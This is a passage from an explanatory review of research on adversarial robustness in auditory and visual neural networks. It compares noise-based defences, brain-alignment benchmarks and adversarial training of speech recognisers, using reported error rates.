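Real neurons respond slightly differently each time the same sound arrives. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) tested whether such variability could protect an artificial network. They added fresh random noise to the cochleagram each time a word-recognition network processed a sound, and compared this network with an adversarially trained one of the same design.

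Increasing the noise made the network more robust up to a point, then less robust. At the best noise level, its accuracy on perturbed speech was only slightly below that of the adversarially trained network. This is compatible with the failure of random perturbations in the metamer study, because those had to be as small as the adversarial ones, while Dapello and colleagues could raise the noise until it worked best.

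Some of the protection came from what the network learned while training with noise, because it was still much more robust than an ordinary network after the researchers switched the noise off. Leaving the noise on added further protection, for a reason that resembles the argument for randomised smoothing. The noise turns each recording into a cloud of slightly different cochleagrams, and the clouds for a clean recording and a weakly perturbed one overlap. To measure the overlap, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two clouds apart. It did worse as the perturbations became smaller, so the later stages of the network had less information to distinguish the attacked recording from the clean one.

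In the image networks that Dapello and colleagues examined, adversarial training kept the activations for a picture and its perturbed versions close together from layer to layer, while noise spread them out. The audio network resembled the adversarially trained one when the noise was off, but not when it was on. Two networks can therefore be similarly robust but have quite different internal responses, which is another reason not to treat robustness as a measure of human likeness.

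Too much noise also makes different categories overlap. This trade-off appeared in a small image network, whose accuracy on normal pictures fell steadily as the noise increased.

Dapello and colleagues suggest that their audio network learned a more human-like representation. They inferred this from its robustness and report no listening test like the one Feather and colleagues later used, so the suggestion faces the same objection as any other inference from robustness. In the comparison of image networks, the network trained with noise had the less recognisable metamers.

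### Human-like image models and security

A larger study, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025), tested instead whether models that resemble people are harder to fool. It compared 118 image models on 106 benchmarks. Some measure how well a model predicts activity in the visual cortex, others whether it makes the same judgements as people, and others how well it handles practical tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. The researchers then attacked every model with a standard set of four attacks at three strengths.

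| Average score on | Variation in robustness explained |
|---|---|
| Brain activity | Up to 13% |
| Human judgements | 7.1%, and only against the weakest attack |
| Practical tasks | Up to 27% |

On average, more human-like vision models were only slightly more robust to adversarial attacks. Some benchmarks predicted robustness much better, particularly those that measure how models respond to texture or whether they classify objects by shape. A few of the 106 benchmarks would do well by chance, but chance is less likely to explain the result when the best predictors measure related things. Relying on shape does not guarantee human-like invariances, however, since Feather and colleagues' image networks trained to use shape still had metamers that humans could not recognise.

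Hoak and colleagues also question noise as a defence. They had to leave out seven models with a front end based on the visual cortex because the attacks did not run properly on them, and they suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how robust such models are. If so, the two image networks in Feather and colleagues' comparison may not have been equally robust.

The doubt applies less to the auditory network. Dapello and colleagues averaged over eight samples of the noise at each step of their attack, so that the noise would not stop the search from finding the best direction. Much of the benefit also remained with the noise switched off. A wider range of attacks might still lower the network's score.

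### Full recognisers and the cost on normal speech

Training a recogniser on whole sentences is harder than training a network to pick one word, because an error in one word can affect the next. In the newest study, from October 2026, Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned public recognisers with ordinary training, standard adversarial training, and their own variant of it, TransferBreaker. TransferBreaker includes perturbations built on the public model and penalises the encoder if its output for perturbed speech differs from the public model's output for clean speech.

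The table gives word error rates. The figures for normal speech and transferred perturbations are averages over four recognisers and three languages. The white-box figures cover two of the recognisers in Polish and Portuguese.

| Training | Normal speech | Perturbations built on the public model | White-box perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% | – |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% | 54.1–61.6% |
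| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% | 54.5–61.0% |

Standard adversarial training more than halved the errors from transferred perturbations but increased errors on normal speech by about a quarter. It took about seven times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and TransferBreaker took 12 to 13 times as long.

Even the adversarially trained recognisers got more than half the words wrong when the attack had white-box access, although the perturbations were very faint. Nafez and colleagues estimated intelligibility at 0.97 out of 1, using a formula rather than listeners. If people do follow the words that easily, the recognisers are still much more sensitive to these perturbations than people are.

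The results for ordinary disturbances are more encouraging. The researchers tested three recognisers in Polish with a babble of voices in the background and with the compression used for mobile calls. In five of the six comparisons, the TransferBreaker version made fewer errors than the ordinary one, although it had done worse on clean speech. Babble raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0 from 12.2% to 22.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 16.8% to 20.7% with TransferBreaker. People also cope well with such disturbances, so the recognisers may have moved towards sturdier features. This is only indirect evidence that the features are more human, because a recogniser could resist babble without using the same features as a listener.

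Protection also depends heavily on the kind of change used in training. *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, from June 2026, reports error rates of 5.7% to 5.9% on clean English for four adversarially trained versions of a small Whisper model, compared with 4.75% for the original. Attacks that add sound to the recording raised the original's error rate to between 40% and almost 100%, while the trained versions' rates stayed between 6% and 39%. The researchers built these attacks on the original model, so attacks tailored to the trained versions would probably do more damage.

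The trained versions did far worse against the main attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which alters the speech itself. Their error rates were 67% to 71%, hardly better than the original's 75%, although people could still transcribe the altered speech with few mistakes. If adversarial training had given the recogniser the features that people use, it should have protected the recogniser against these changes too.
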